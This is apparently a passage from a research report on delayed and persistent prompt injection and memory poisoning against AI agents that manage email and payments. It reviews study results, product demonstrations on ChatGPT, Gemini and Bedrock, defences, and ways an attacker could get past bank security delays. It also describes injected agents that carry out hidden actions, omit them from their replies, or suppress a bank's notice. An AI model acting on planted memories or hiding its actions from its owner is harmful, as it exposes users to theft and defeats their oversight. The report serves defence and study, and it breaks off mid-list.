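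On average, OpenClaw saved the false rule to memory in 73.7% of attempts, and the rule caused a leak in 55.5% of tests in a new session. For Claude Code, the figures were 66.9% and 81.7%. If the later tests all started with the rule in memory, multiplying the averages gives rough end-to-end success rates of 41% for OpenClaw and 55% for Claude Code. Plain text was by far the most effective format. OpenClaw saved the rule from 99.4% of texts but only 54.5% of images, perhaps because it needed a separate step to read an image and was more likely to treat the result as untrusted.

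One combination, Claude Code with the Qwen3-Max model, leaked information in 6.4% of the sessions in which it first read the malicious source, but in 70% of later sessions. Most of the gap is probably because only the later task matched the planted rule. A test limited to the first session would still have missed most of the danger.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied memory systems that select and rewrite information before storing it. These should be harder to attack, because rewriting can drop or alter the planted instruction. The attacker can talk to an assistant whose memory a team shares, or plant material that someone's personal assistant will read. The attacker also chooses a trigger phrase, which must appear in a later request or in something the agent reads.

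In its best result, the attack succeeded in 95% of tests, which shows that rewriting doesn't reliably remove a planted instruction. Sharing the memory helps this attacker considerably, since anyone on the team, or anyone who has taken over a team member's account, can both plant the instruction and trigger it.

| Study | What the attacker needs | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Control of one document | The user shares it with the agent |
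| Leong | One or two documents in a collection the agent searches | The user asks the agent to save the rules it finds |
| Torres and colleagues | The user's email address | The agent processes the inbox automatically |
| Huang and colleagues | A published text, PDF or image | The user gives it to the agent |
| Wang and colleagues | Access to a shared assistant, or material an agent will read | The trigger phrase appears later |

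The attacker in Torres's study is probably the most relevant to someone whose agent handles both email and payments, because anyone who knows the email address can send a message, and can send another if the first one fails.

### Defences that stop the memory being written

Pulipaka and colleagues tested several ways of stopping an agent from saving false memories. The simplest was a general warning, in the model's standing instructions, that documents might contain malicious requests. It barely helped GPT-5.4, which still saved 96.8% of the false memories about behaviour. A longer set of instructions, refined automatically against earlier failures, cut this to zero.

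The longer instructions were less reliable once the researchers adjusted the attack to get around them. The writing rate for behaviour rose from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi and from 1.2% to 15.2% on GPT-5.5, while Sonnet and Gemini stayed at zero. Clearly marking the document as untrusted also had uneven results, cutting GPT-5.5's rate to 4.6% but leaving DeepSeek's at 78.8%.

A company that changes the model behind its assistant would therefore need to test its defences again. The instructions did not stop models from saving information when the user directly asked them to.

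Scanning documents before the agent reads them looks promising. The best scanner Pulipaka and colleagues tried scored above 0.96 out of 1 for locating the malicious passage. They could also distinguish poisoned documents from harmless ones using patterns in a model's internal activity, but this requires access to the model's internals.

Leong's results suggest that a scanner needs to be a capable model. Two small language models never flagged the false compliance rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms on ten harmless documents. But all 50 trials used the same malicious document, and Leong didn't test these scanners as part of a working agent.

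### Defences after the memory exists

Huang and colleagues found that in many settings a targeted warning made agents less likely to write the false rule to memory, but it gave limited protection to agents that had already stored it.

Leong's main defence experiment tested nine downloadable models in 2,520 attack runs, with and without six defences. Two defences filtered the user's messages, where the false rule never appeared. Two others checked the retrieved documents but failed to recognise the rule. Security instructions made no difference to the seven models whose results were stable enough to interpret.

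The sixth defence removed the tool that reads a stored memory and cut those seven models' leak rate from 99.6% to zero. But an agent that can't read its memory loses much of the benefit of having one, and Leong didn't measure that loss. The defence failed on some other models, which searched the document collection and found the malicious rule again. Mistral Large 3 leaked in 39 of 40 runs this way.

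GPT-5.1 did the same in 74 of 99 runs of a separate experiment. When Leong removed its document search as well, the leaks stopped. Deleting a false memory may therefore do little if the agent can still reach the source. Some models had also saved the attacker's details under more than one heading, so deleting one entry could leave the address behind, much as the password reset left the thief's bank account on Heide Bartnett's plan.

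Another experiment labeled each retrieved memory as unvalidated. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each still leaked in all 50 runs. A direct order not to follow forwarding rules from memory stopped all leaks by GPT-5.1 but had no effect on GPT-4.1-mini.

A more selective defence left the memory readable but removed any email address that the user hadn't mentioned in the current message. It stopped every leak on the three models with interpretable results. It works a little like an allowlist of addresses the user has just named. This would be inconvenient for someone who wants the agent to remember addresses, and Leong notes that an attacker could disguise an address to get past the defence.

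Torres and colleagues combined the two approaches in a defence called AM-Sentry, which uses a policy to limit what the agent may save and can also screen each memory when the agent retrieves it. They report that their attack succeeded far less often against AM-Sentry, and that the agent remained almost as useful.

Pulipaka and colleagues didn't systematically test whether users would find and delete false memories. This gap is important because most security delays depend on the account owner noticing something. An assistant could hold any memory that came from an outside document until the user confirmed it. Users might approve these requests without reading them, and the login study by Markert and colleagues gives little reason to expect them to pay much attention. But a question about a forwarding rule the user has never heard of should be easier to judge than a vague security alert.

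### How long the instructions had to wait

The experiments measured delay in sessions. Pulipaka and colleagues tested each memory in one later session, as did Huang and colleagues. Leong's sequence was the longest of the three because it included two harmless sessions, but a computer can run all four of its sessions in a few minutes. None of the experiments left a memory in place for days or weeks of normal use.

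Leong's harmless sessions also gave the agent almost no new information that could compete with the false rule, because the calendar and search tools returned no results. In 1,480 of the 2,520 attack runs on downloadable models, the agent searched the document collection again during a harmless session and could see the malicious documents a second time. The rule stayed available in memory, but for these models the experiment can't show that memory alone kept the attack going.

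Pulipaka's tests come closer to a full memory. For the system that always returned the most similar entries, the researchers stored the false memory among harmless ones, for a total of 40 to 60 entries, and the system still usually retrieved it in related tasks. Wang and colleagues tested whether an instruction could survive being rewritten before it was stored, which doesn't show whether it would survive months of later summaries, corrections and deletions.

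Time could help the attacker by giving a stored memory more chances to take effect, or hurt the attacker by giving it more chances to disappear. In the end-to-end results for GPT-5.5, 65 of 79 written memories led to the attacker's action in a related task, compared with 2 of 85 in an unrelated one. At those rates, if one task in 20 is related, a stored memory has roughly a 6% chance of taking effect in any one task and a 73% chance of doing so at least once in 20 tasks. If the memory also has a 5% chance of disappearing after each task, the 20-task chance falls to roughly 52%.

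The share of related tasks and the rate of loss are invented, and the calculation treats each task as independent, although an agent that ignores a memory once may be more likely to ignore it again. Even so, a test with only one later task could seriously underestimate the risk from a memory that stays for months. In Pulipaka's agent tests, most models rarely refused a malicious memory openly. They usually ignored it and finished the user's task, so the user got no warning that the memory was there.

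The harmful actions in these experiments were also much simpler than stealing money from a protected account. Huang's agents worked with files that stood in for email, calendars, shared documents and forms, and a typical attack added an outsider to a meeting. Leong's agents sent simulated emails, and the assistant in Torres's study handled email and calendars. Pulipaka's workspace included financial work, but the study tested whether the agent performed or attempted a simulated action.

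In the experiments by Pulipaka, Leong and Huang, the planted instruction had to last until one suitable request, and the harmful action then took effect immediately. None of the experiments involved a real payment or security delay. The agents didn't have to add a payee in one session, wait for a hold to end and then pay in another, and no bank sent the owner a notice that the agent might hide or explain away.

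## Delayed and persistent prompt injection in products in use

Since 2024, researchers have planted lasting or delayed instructions in released products, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Businesses have tried to make the public's assistants recommend them by planting similar instructions. But as of early October 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public case in which a real user lost money or data because a planted instruction took effect after a delay.

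### Instructions in ChatGPT's memory

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could add false entries to ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI closed his report because it considered the problem a model safety issue, not a security one. A month later he sent a more alarming demonstration, which he describes in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

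The demonstration worked because ChatGPT would save an instruction from a page the user had asked it to read, and because a flaw in its Mac app let text leak to an outside server. Once the instruction was in memory, the app sent the attacker everything the user typed and every reply, in that conversation and all later ones, even if the user never visited the page again.

OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024, but web pages and documents could still add memories. Rehberger had first reported that kind of leak in April 2023, and an earlier fix had covered only the web version of ChatGPT. The 2024 fix stopped the theft he had shown, but a planted instruction that stays in memory can become dangerous again if someone finds another way to get data out.

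In October 2024, a demonstration used ChatGPT's memory to make it keep fetching new instructions from a page the attacker could edit (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026, *The Promptware Kill Chain*). This particularly helps a patient attacker, who doesn't have to decide in advance what the assistant should do. Tenable's *HackedGPT* later described seven weaknesses and attack techniques, including ways to extract private information from users' saved memories.

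Radware's *ZombieAgent* described a shared file that planted an instruction, which ChatGPT then carried out before answering each of the user's questions. Brodt and colleagues date *ZombieAgent* to January 2026, more than a year after OpenAI's fix. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* reported the same weakness in a coding assistant, which saved memories without asking its user.

### Waiting for the user to reply

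Google had a safeguard against this kind of attack. Gemini generally wouldn't use certain sensitive tools, apparently including the one that saves memories, while it was processing untrusted material. Rehberger got around this by making the instruction take effect only when the user sent their next message.

In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a user asks Gemini to summarise a document an attacker wrote. The summary ends with a question to keep the user talking. When the user gives an ordinary reply, Gemini saves false facts about the user, as if the user had asked it to.

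A delay of one message was enough to make the attacker's request seem to come from the user. Gemini was less cautious when responding to the user than when processing the attacker's document. Singapore's banks had a similar problem with payments from phones they already trusted.

Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the underlying technique. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low and had not announced a fix when he published his account in 2025. Gemini does tell the user when it saves a memory and links to the saved entries, so an attentive user could catch the change. The false facts in the demonstration were also harmless, but a false entry about where to send a supplier's payments could do much more damage.

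An attacker can also leave the instruction outside the assistant's memory. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks that put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. An invitation could sit in the calendar until the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. In several scenarios, Gemini still did nothing suspicious until the user thanked it. It then opened the windows, turned on the boiler or started a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

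The attacker needed only the victim's email address, although some calendar settings would block invitations from strangers. The researchers ran all experiments on their own accounts. They listed long-term memory among the weaknesses they studied, but relied on Rehberger's work instead of testing it again.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By late June, Google had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected instructions. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, and estimated that defences could reduce them to medium or lower.

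The confirmations are probably the most important of these changes. Someone who has just asked about Tuesday's meetings should find it strange to see a request to open the windows. A false request that resembled what the user was already doing would be harder to spot.

### A memory that can last a year

In both Gemini attacks, the planted text had to survive only briefly before it took effect. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, studied an agent that could keep its memories for much longer. The team built the agent, a travel chatbot, on Amazon Bedrock, a released platform that companies use to make their own agents. The chatbot was a test agent and had no customers.

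The attacker first had to persuade the user to give the chatbot a link. Hidden text on the linked page then changed the summary that the chatbot wrote for its memory at the end of the session. The user saw nothing unusual in that conversation, but in later conversations the chatbot quietly sent the user's conversation history to the attacker.

Developers can set Bedrock to keep these summaries for up to 365 days, far longer than any security delay described earlier. The demonstration didn't test whether the instruction would still work after months of normal use.

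Unit 42 had also left Bedrock's guardrails off. Amazon replied that turning on its filter for prompt attacks provides effective protection, and Unit 42 agreed that Bedrock itself had no vulnerability. The test shows a risk for developers who use the default settings, but not how often the attack would work against a protected agent.

| Product | What stayed behind | How long it could last | What set it off |
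|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | An instruction in memory | Until the user deleted it | Any later message |
| Gemini with a document, 2025 | False facts in memory | Until the user deleted them | A reply saved them, and a later question brought them up |
| Gemini with a calendar, 2025 | An invitation | As long as Gemini could find it | A question about events, sometimes followed by thanks |
| Bedrock test agent, 2025 | An instruction in a session summary | Up to 365 days | A later session |

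Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and marked 17 as involving some form of persistence. In nine of these, the instruction stayed in material the product might look up, such as an email or invitation. In six, it stayed somewhere the product would load automatically, such as its memory.

The review argues that an instruction in memory is certain to become active again, while one in an email may or may not, depending on what the user asks. That claim is too strong as a general rule, since Pulipaka and colleagues found in their experiments that planted memories rarely took effect in unrelated tasks. But it fits the 2024 version of ChatGPT, which loaded the planted instruction into every new conversation.

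### Businesses that planted recommendations

The best evidence of these attacks on real people comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were adding hidden instructions to "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the business as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

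Microsoft's security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software made the buttons easy to add.

These numbers count distinct prompts, not the people who clicked on them or the assistants that saved the instruction. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, but gave no success rate. The count could also be too low, because it might miss buttons that nobody linked to in an email. Microsoft benefits from customers' concern because it sells software that can search for these links. However, it published its search method, and other organisations can check their own email.

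Unlike in the earlier demonstrations, the text appears in the box where the user normally types. An assistant that treats instructions from web pages with caution may therefore be less cautious with this text. The user can see the request, though few people will read it closely if they expect only a summary.

Nobody has shown that these buttons led to a theft. Their likely effect is a biased answer weeks later, when the user has forgotten the click. That answer could still cost the user a lot of money. One financial blog tried to become the assistant's preferred source on cryptocurrency, and a fraudulent investment site could copy the method.

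Microsoft says it has added several protections to its Copilot assistant, including filters for known attacks and controls that let users see and delete memories. In multiple cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. It also sensibly advises users to check the assistant's saved memories regularly, but doubts that people who suspected a problem would know how.

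### Looking for a theft

The closest public case to a criminal attack with a waiting instruction involves a file in a real customer's Downloads folder. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that a company called Forever Security found the file, which looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for an AI agent to install malware and steal the tokens that keep a user logged in.

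A file like this can sit in a folder with no effect until someone starts an agent there. Forever Security said it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. It couldn't establish how the file had arrived, though it suspected a compromised website. It reproduced the attack with two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and said there was nothing for either company to patch because such agents are meant to follow instruction files. This is one security company's account of one customer, but it suggests that criminals have at least tried the method.

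In November 2024, someone posing as an administrator used prompt injection to get an AI agent called Freysa to release $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The attack involved no delay, and Brodt and colleagues record no persistence in it. The attacker spoke directly to the agent and didn't need to leave anything in its memory.

Specialists also think attackers have rarely used poisoned memories so far. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that most examples still come from researchers. He expects attackers to adopt the technique as a quiet way to keep their access.

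Interest in attacking AI agents appears to be growing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through the material those agents read. A month earlier, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams that had broken AI agents in about ten days, one of them through poisoned memory. Neither report establishes that anyone has used a delayed instruction to steal.

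The lack of known thefts is only moderately reassuring, because a victim would have to connect a strange action to a document that the agent read weeks earlier. Someone who found an unauthorised payment might blame a stolen password, and a bank might decide that the customer had made the payment, as the ombudsman did with Miss B's small payments. Criminals may also have no reason to wait if an immediate instruction works just as well. Investigators could learn more if agents recorded where each memory came from, as Kasabji recommends.

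### How well models resisted in 2026

Developers' own tests suggest that the best models have become much harder to attack. The most detailed comparison, in Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5, uses a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card.

The table also includes Opus 5's browser results from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and OpenAI's August figures from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The February figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

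| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of instructions in outside material | Average over attempts | 3.77% |
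| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test but usually failed in the graphical one if the attacker could keep trying, so a single number is a poor summary of how well a model resists attacks.

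The number of attempts an attacker gets matters a lot, especially against an agent that reads incoming email. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attack on Opus 5 was ten times as likely to succeed with up to 15 attempts as with one.

More attempts don't help indefinitely, though. In an earlier Gray Swan test, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. At least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, compared with the roughly 99% expected if every attempt had been independent. The gap is probably because some situations were much harder to attack than others.

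Companies also count success in different ways. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser, it let an automated attacker try 100 times in each environment and reported that 1.4% of individual attacks worked with improved safeguards. The chance that at least one attack would work in a given environment could have been much higher.

The zero attack success rate for Opus 5's browser agent also needs careful interpretation. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successes about 5% of the time. Real attackers will also look for situations that the test left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

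Independent results are harder to find. Gray Swan is a separate company, but the comparison appeared in Anthropic's own system card. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a May 2026 leaderboard for another benchmark, lists attack success rates of 10.7% for Opus 4.6, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It doesn't give the number of attempts. The ranking is consistent with Anthropic's claim that Claude models are harder to attack, but it covers older models.

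None of these published figures is described as the result of a test of persistent memory or delayed triggers. A model could do well on an ordinary injection test and still save a false memory that causes trouble later. For example, 20.8% of attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the model saved more than 90% of the false memories when it managed its own memory in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. The two sets of tests used different attacks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. A useful system card would report how often the model saves a planted instruction and how often it acts on that instruction in a later session.

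## Which of these strategies a patient prompt-injection attacker could reproduce

A prompt-injection attacker could probably reproduce all four strategies for getting past a security delay, although no one seems to have published a test of any of them against a real bank's hold. Using exemptions is the easiest, because an AI agent often already works in its owner's logged-in session. There is laboratory evidence for some of the steps in waiting and in preparing recipients. Reassuring the owner is the least tested strategy.

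In this section, the agent can make payments for its owner, and the attacker controls only something the agent reads, such as an email or an invoice.

### Waiting for the delay to end

The thief in the Abbott case had to stay unnoticed for seven days and then phone again. Whether an injected instruction has to last that long depends on what the delay postpones.

At bunq, the delay holds a payment that someone has already requested. The attacker only needs the agent to request it once, so the injected instruction doesn't need to survive in the agent's memory. At Abbott, the delay applied to a new bank account, and someone had to request the transfer after the delay ended. An attacker there would need an instruction that survives the delay and takes effect afterwards.

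Keeping an instruction in memory requires nothing from the attacker, though the experiments described earlier didn't test whether the instruction could last through days or weeks of normal use.

An attacker can often get past a short delay without controlling exactly when the planted instruction takes effect. Suppose it takes effect when the agent next handles a certain kind of invoice, and such invoices arrive at random, about once a week. The chance that the first one arrives too early, during a 24-hour delay, is 1 − e^(−1/7), or about 13%. With a seven-day delay, that chance rises to 63%.

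Agents sometimes act too early. Leong designed the planted forwarding rule to take effect in the fourth session, but one model, Qwen-3-32B, emailed the attacker in the third session in all 40 runs with added security instructions, then did it again in the fourth. If a bank's delay were still running, an early attempt would fail or start another hold, and the owner might get an extra notice. The agent might learn from the bank's error message when to try again, as the Abbott impostor did from the call centre, and could then retry without help from the attacker. These experiments didn't test that.

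The remedy is to require the owner's approval rather than let a payment go through when the owner doesn't object. Mirani and colleagues suggest that exchanges consider postponing a suspicious transaction until the user has verified it through at least two additional factors or communication methods. An attacker gains nothing by waiting if the payment can't go out without that approval.

The owner also needs a way to cancel payments that doesn't go through the agent. *TrustBound* (2026) gives the example of a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply. The business pauses the agent, but the request may still be in the payment provider's queue and may complete minutes later. Shutting down a compromised agent is therefore not a complete fix, just as the new password wasn't for Bartnett. According to *TrustBound*, the owner has to determine separately whether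 any payment can still happen under permission given earlier and which payments have already happened.

### Recipients that the agent adds early

A human fraudster needs access to the victim's account and enough time for a new payee to become trusted. An agent with permission to add payees gives a prompt-injection attacker that access. The agent could add the attacker's account as a payee on the day it reads the malicious document, which would start the waiting period weeks before any payment.

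The payment itself might not need a planted instruction. If the attacker's account is on the payee list under a real supplier's name, the agent could select it for that supplier's next genuine invoice, much as the Tide customer selected a scammer's account by mistake. Cleaning the agent's memory wouldn't remove the danger, because the account would still be on the bank's payee list. This is an inference, but such an attack needs fewer things to go right than one in which the agent must remember an instruction for weeks.

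In the closest experiment, Huang and colleagues planted a rule that made the agent add the attacker's account as an attendee whenever it created a calendar event. In a new session, the rule worked in 96.7% of tests on Claude Code and 87.8% on OpenClaw, both running models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The equivalent rates for email were 76.7% and 37.8%. Adding an attendee is similar to adding a payee because in both cases the agent adds an outsider to a list while doing something the user asked for. But the attacker didn't have to wait in the calendar test, and a bank may ask for a code before it saves a new payee.

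False payment details also seem like the kind of memory an agent would use. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories were most effective when they resembled useful context, such as a preference or a workflow requirement. A note that a supplier has changed banks fits that description, and genuine suppliers do send their customers such notices.

A bank can defend against this by counting a recipient's age from when the owner confirms the recipient, instead of from when the agent adds it. The bank should restart the count if the agent changes an existing supplier's account number.

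### Exemptions that already cover the agent

Criminals in Singapore needed malware or a persuasive story to take control of the victim's phone. An iPhone thief might have to travel to the owner's home. A prompt-injection attacker can skip such steps if the agent already runs on the owner's computer, in a session where the owner has logged in. The bank may then see the usual device, location and browser, because they are genuine.

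The best evidence comes from agents that operate websites by looking at the screen and clicking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks on screen-operating agents succeeded 3.1% of the time on average and 16.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results show that an attacker can get an agent to click the wrong button, but the websites were simulations, such as booking systems and approval pages, so the competition didn't test whether an injected agent could get a real bank to drop a delay. If an injected agent clicked the wrong button in a real session, the bank would have little reason to think that anyone but the owner had clicked it.

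Some standard advice leaves this gap open. Mirani and colleagues recommend waiting periods for risky actions "especially if they do not originate from a trusted device". That works against a thief with a stolen password, but it would favour an injected agent. They also recommend a waiting period for creating an API key, a credential that lets software use the account. This is more useful, but a wait when the owner first connects an agent doesn't protect against an injection in a document the agent reads months later.

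Banks could instead give each agent its own login, with lower limits and no exemption for familiar devices. An agent that uses the ordinary website in the owner's session would bypass these restrictions, so it is safest not to exempt any payment to a new recipient from the delay. An exchange can also ask the owner to confirm an action on a different registered device, which Mirani and colleagues mention as a check for fraud. This works only if the agent can't operate both devices.

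### Reassurance from an injected agent

The caller who defrauded the Co-op customer first had to win his trust. An agent already has some of its owner's trust, and the owner may ask it why a payment is pending. The agent could then give a false explanation, or it could never mention the payment.

Good evidence supports the second possibility. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested 949 combinations of user task and injected task, 144 of them in a simulated bank. It checked whether the agent carried out the injected task and whether its final reply gave any sign of it. The table shows the results of the paper's own attack, with no defences in place.

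| Model | Attack succeeded | Succeeded with no sign in the reply | Share of successes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

An agent can hide an action without lying. Lee and colleagues found that the final reply usually describes whatever the agent did last. When the agent carried out the injected task and then returned to the user's request, its reply tended to cover only the request. A user who asks what they spent in March may get a correct answer that doesn't mention the password the agent changed along the way.

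One defence checked each action against the user's task before allowing it. On Qwen3-235B, it cut the attack success rate from 55.4% to 11.2%. Almost all of the remaining successful attacks (10.8 of the 11.2 percentage points) left no sign in the reply, so a clean reply still did not mean the attack had failed.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones do better. In the competition, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and hide it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Gemini carried out the harmful action, its reply also passed the concealment tests about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Opus 4.5.

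Neither study tested the situation that matters most for a security delay, in which an owner sees a pending payment, asks the agent about it and then decides whether to cancel. Both studies relied largely on language models to judge the replies. Lee and colleagues also note that users might spot an attack later in a longer conversation. An injected agent might be less persuasive than a practised caller, or more persuasive, because it can refer to real invoices and suppliers. A direct test would show people a bank's notice with an agent's explanation, which would be false in some cases, and count how many people cancel.

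Until someone runs that test, the cautious remedy is to keep the agent out of the decision. The bank would write the notice and show it to the owner where the agent can't add a comment. Owners could still ask the agent about it afterwards, so the notice should advise them to check a new supplier's details by phone, using a number they already had.

### What an injected instruction can't do as well as a person

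A human fraudster learns from replies, as the callers in the Abbott and Co-op cases did, but a prompt-injection attacker often gets none. Huang et al. and Leong both assumed in their experiments that the attacker would get no reply.

Entrants in the competition had a much easier task than a real attacker would. They could read the conversation that led up to the attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could watch the agent's response before submitting an attempt for judging. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. A real attacker would have to guess which bank the agent uses and whether it can add payees.

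Practice can make up for some of this. An attacker can run a copy of a popular agent and refine the instruction before sending it to anyone. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models in 44% to 81% of repeat tests. But practice doesn't guarantee success, because many attacks failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model.

An agent's log can also show which document it read just before it added a payee, whereas a phone call may leave only a worker's notes. Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complex for users to check effectively, which is probably true of most people most of the time. But a program could read the log during a hold and check whether the account number came from the owner, an old contract or an email that arrived that morning. Twenty-four hours is more than enough time for that check, so a hold could be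 useful even when the owner never looks at it.

Finally, an instruction that depends on an exact account number may stop working when the agent's memory changes. If a summary drops one digit, the payment will fail or go to someone else. Using a payee that the agent has already saved at the bank avoids this problem.

### What it can do better

An attacker can reach thousands of agents by sending their users the same email at almost no cost, whereas the Abbott impostor needed several phone calls to rob one person. If the email reached 1,000 agents and worked on 0.5% of them, it would succeed about five times. Pulipaka and colleagues looked for an attack that worked with many different documents and false memories, so that the attacker wouldn't have to write a new one for each victim. In the competition, one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

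A large attack is easier to detect. If many agents start sending money to the same new account, the receiving bank has a good chance of noticing, and a hold gives it time to warn the others. The attacker could use more accounts, but each one takes effort to obtain.

The owner may also rely on the agent to read notices. In one competition scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack hidden in a marketing email made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attacker could hide a bank's notice about a new payee in the same way. In the loss model given earlier, removing the notice makes a loss almost certain with a one-day delay. A human thief has to break into the owner's email to hide the notice, as Bartnett's thief probably did, but an agent that manages the inbox already has access.

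Notices in the bank's app avoid this problem only if the agent doesn't operate the app. For high-risk accounts, Mirani and colleagues also suggest alerts to a trusted third party. If the owner delegates email to an agent, the third party should be someone who reads their own email.

### Confirmation in agent payment systems

Developers of agent payment systems have already built a form of confirmation outside the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of open rules for purchases made by agents. Under its current specification, the shopping agent assembles the details of a purchase, but the user must sign an approval, called a mandate. The user signs through a "Trusted Surface", which AP2 defines as a secure, non-agentic interface that shows the user what they are authorising. AP2 also requires deterministic code, not a language model, to check the mandates.

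This is close to what a delay needs against an agent that might mislead its owner, but it protects less when the owner isn't there. According to VentureBeat, Google designed AP2 so that an agent could complete a purchase without the user present, such as buying an item when its price falls to a certain level. The user then approves a goal in advance and may never see the seller or the payment. Advance approval is reasonable for buying concert tickets from a known shop, but risky for paying an invoice with new bank details.

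A signed approval must also apply only to the transaction the user saw. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) cites research by Lan and colleagues showing that someone could reuse an approval (a replay attack) in versions of AP2 unless the software tied each approval to the circumstances in which the user gave it. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) notes that different parties may handle authorisation, payment, settlement and delivery at different times. An owner's confirmation at one stage doesn't necessarily prevent a change at a later one.

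*Agentic Settlement Protocol* proposes a way for agents to buy things that the seller delivers later, with a refund if necessary. It builds on a pattern that many online businesses already use: a time-limited hold, a step that commits the payment, a cancellation that releases the hold, and a refund that the seller's system calculates. The hold could also serve as a security delay. How well it protected against fraud would depend on who gets the money if the hold expires with no response.

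The law is less settled. The law firm Freshfields (2026) says UK and EU rules require payment firms to use strong customer authentication, normally two independent proofs of identity, when a user initiates an electronic payment. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, says the UK requirements were designed for payments that people initiate and don't suit agents that make many transactions on their own. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told the firm's news service that the core issue is deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave, which he said could happen because of hallucination or the agent's pursuit of its goals. The same question arises when a criminal uses prompt injection to make an agent send a payment.

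According to Payment Expert (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK payment firms, said in March that it would consider whether agent payments need new rules. HM Treasury published its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) in July and gave firms until 6 October to respond. It wants rules that support agent payments while managing the risks to consumers and businesses. The government has committed to letting the FCA set the requirements for strong customer authentication, according to Linklaters. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists the Treasury's response as due in the last quarter of 2026, so there is still time for a rule about who must confirm a new recipient, and where.

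### An agent that pays invoices

The details of such a rule make a large difference. In this invented example, a small company's agent pays 100 invoices a month, eight of them to new recipients. The bank holds any payment to a new recipient, and it could use one of three rules to decide when to release it:

- **Release on silence.** A recipient stops being new 24 hours after the agent adds it. Any held payment then goes out unless the owner has cancelled it.
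- **Confirm held payments.** The same 24-hour clock applies, but a held payment goes out only if the owner also confirms it in the bank's app, on a phone the agent can't operate.
- **Trust from confirmation.** A recipient stays new until the owner confirms it in the app. The 24 hours begin at that point.

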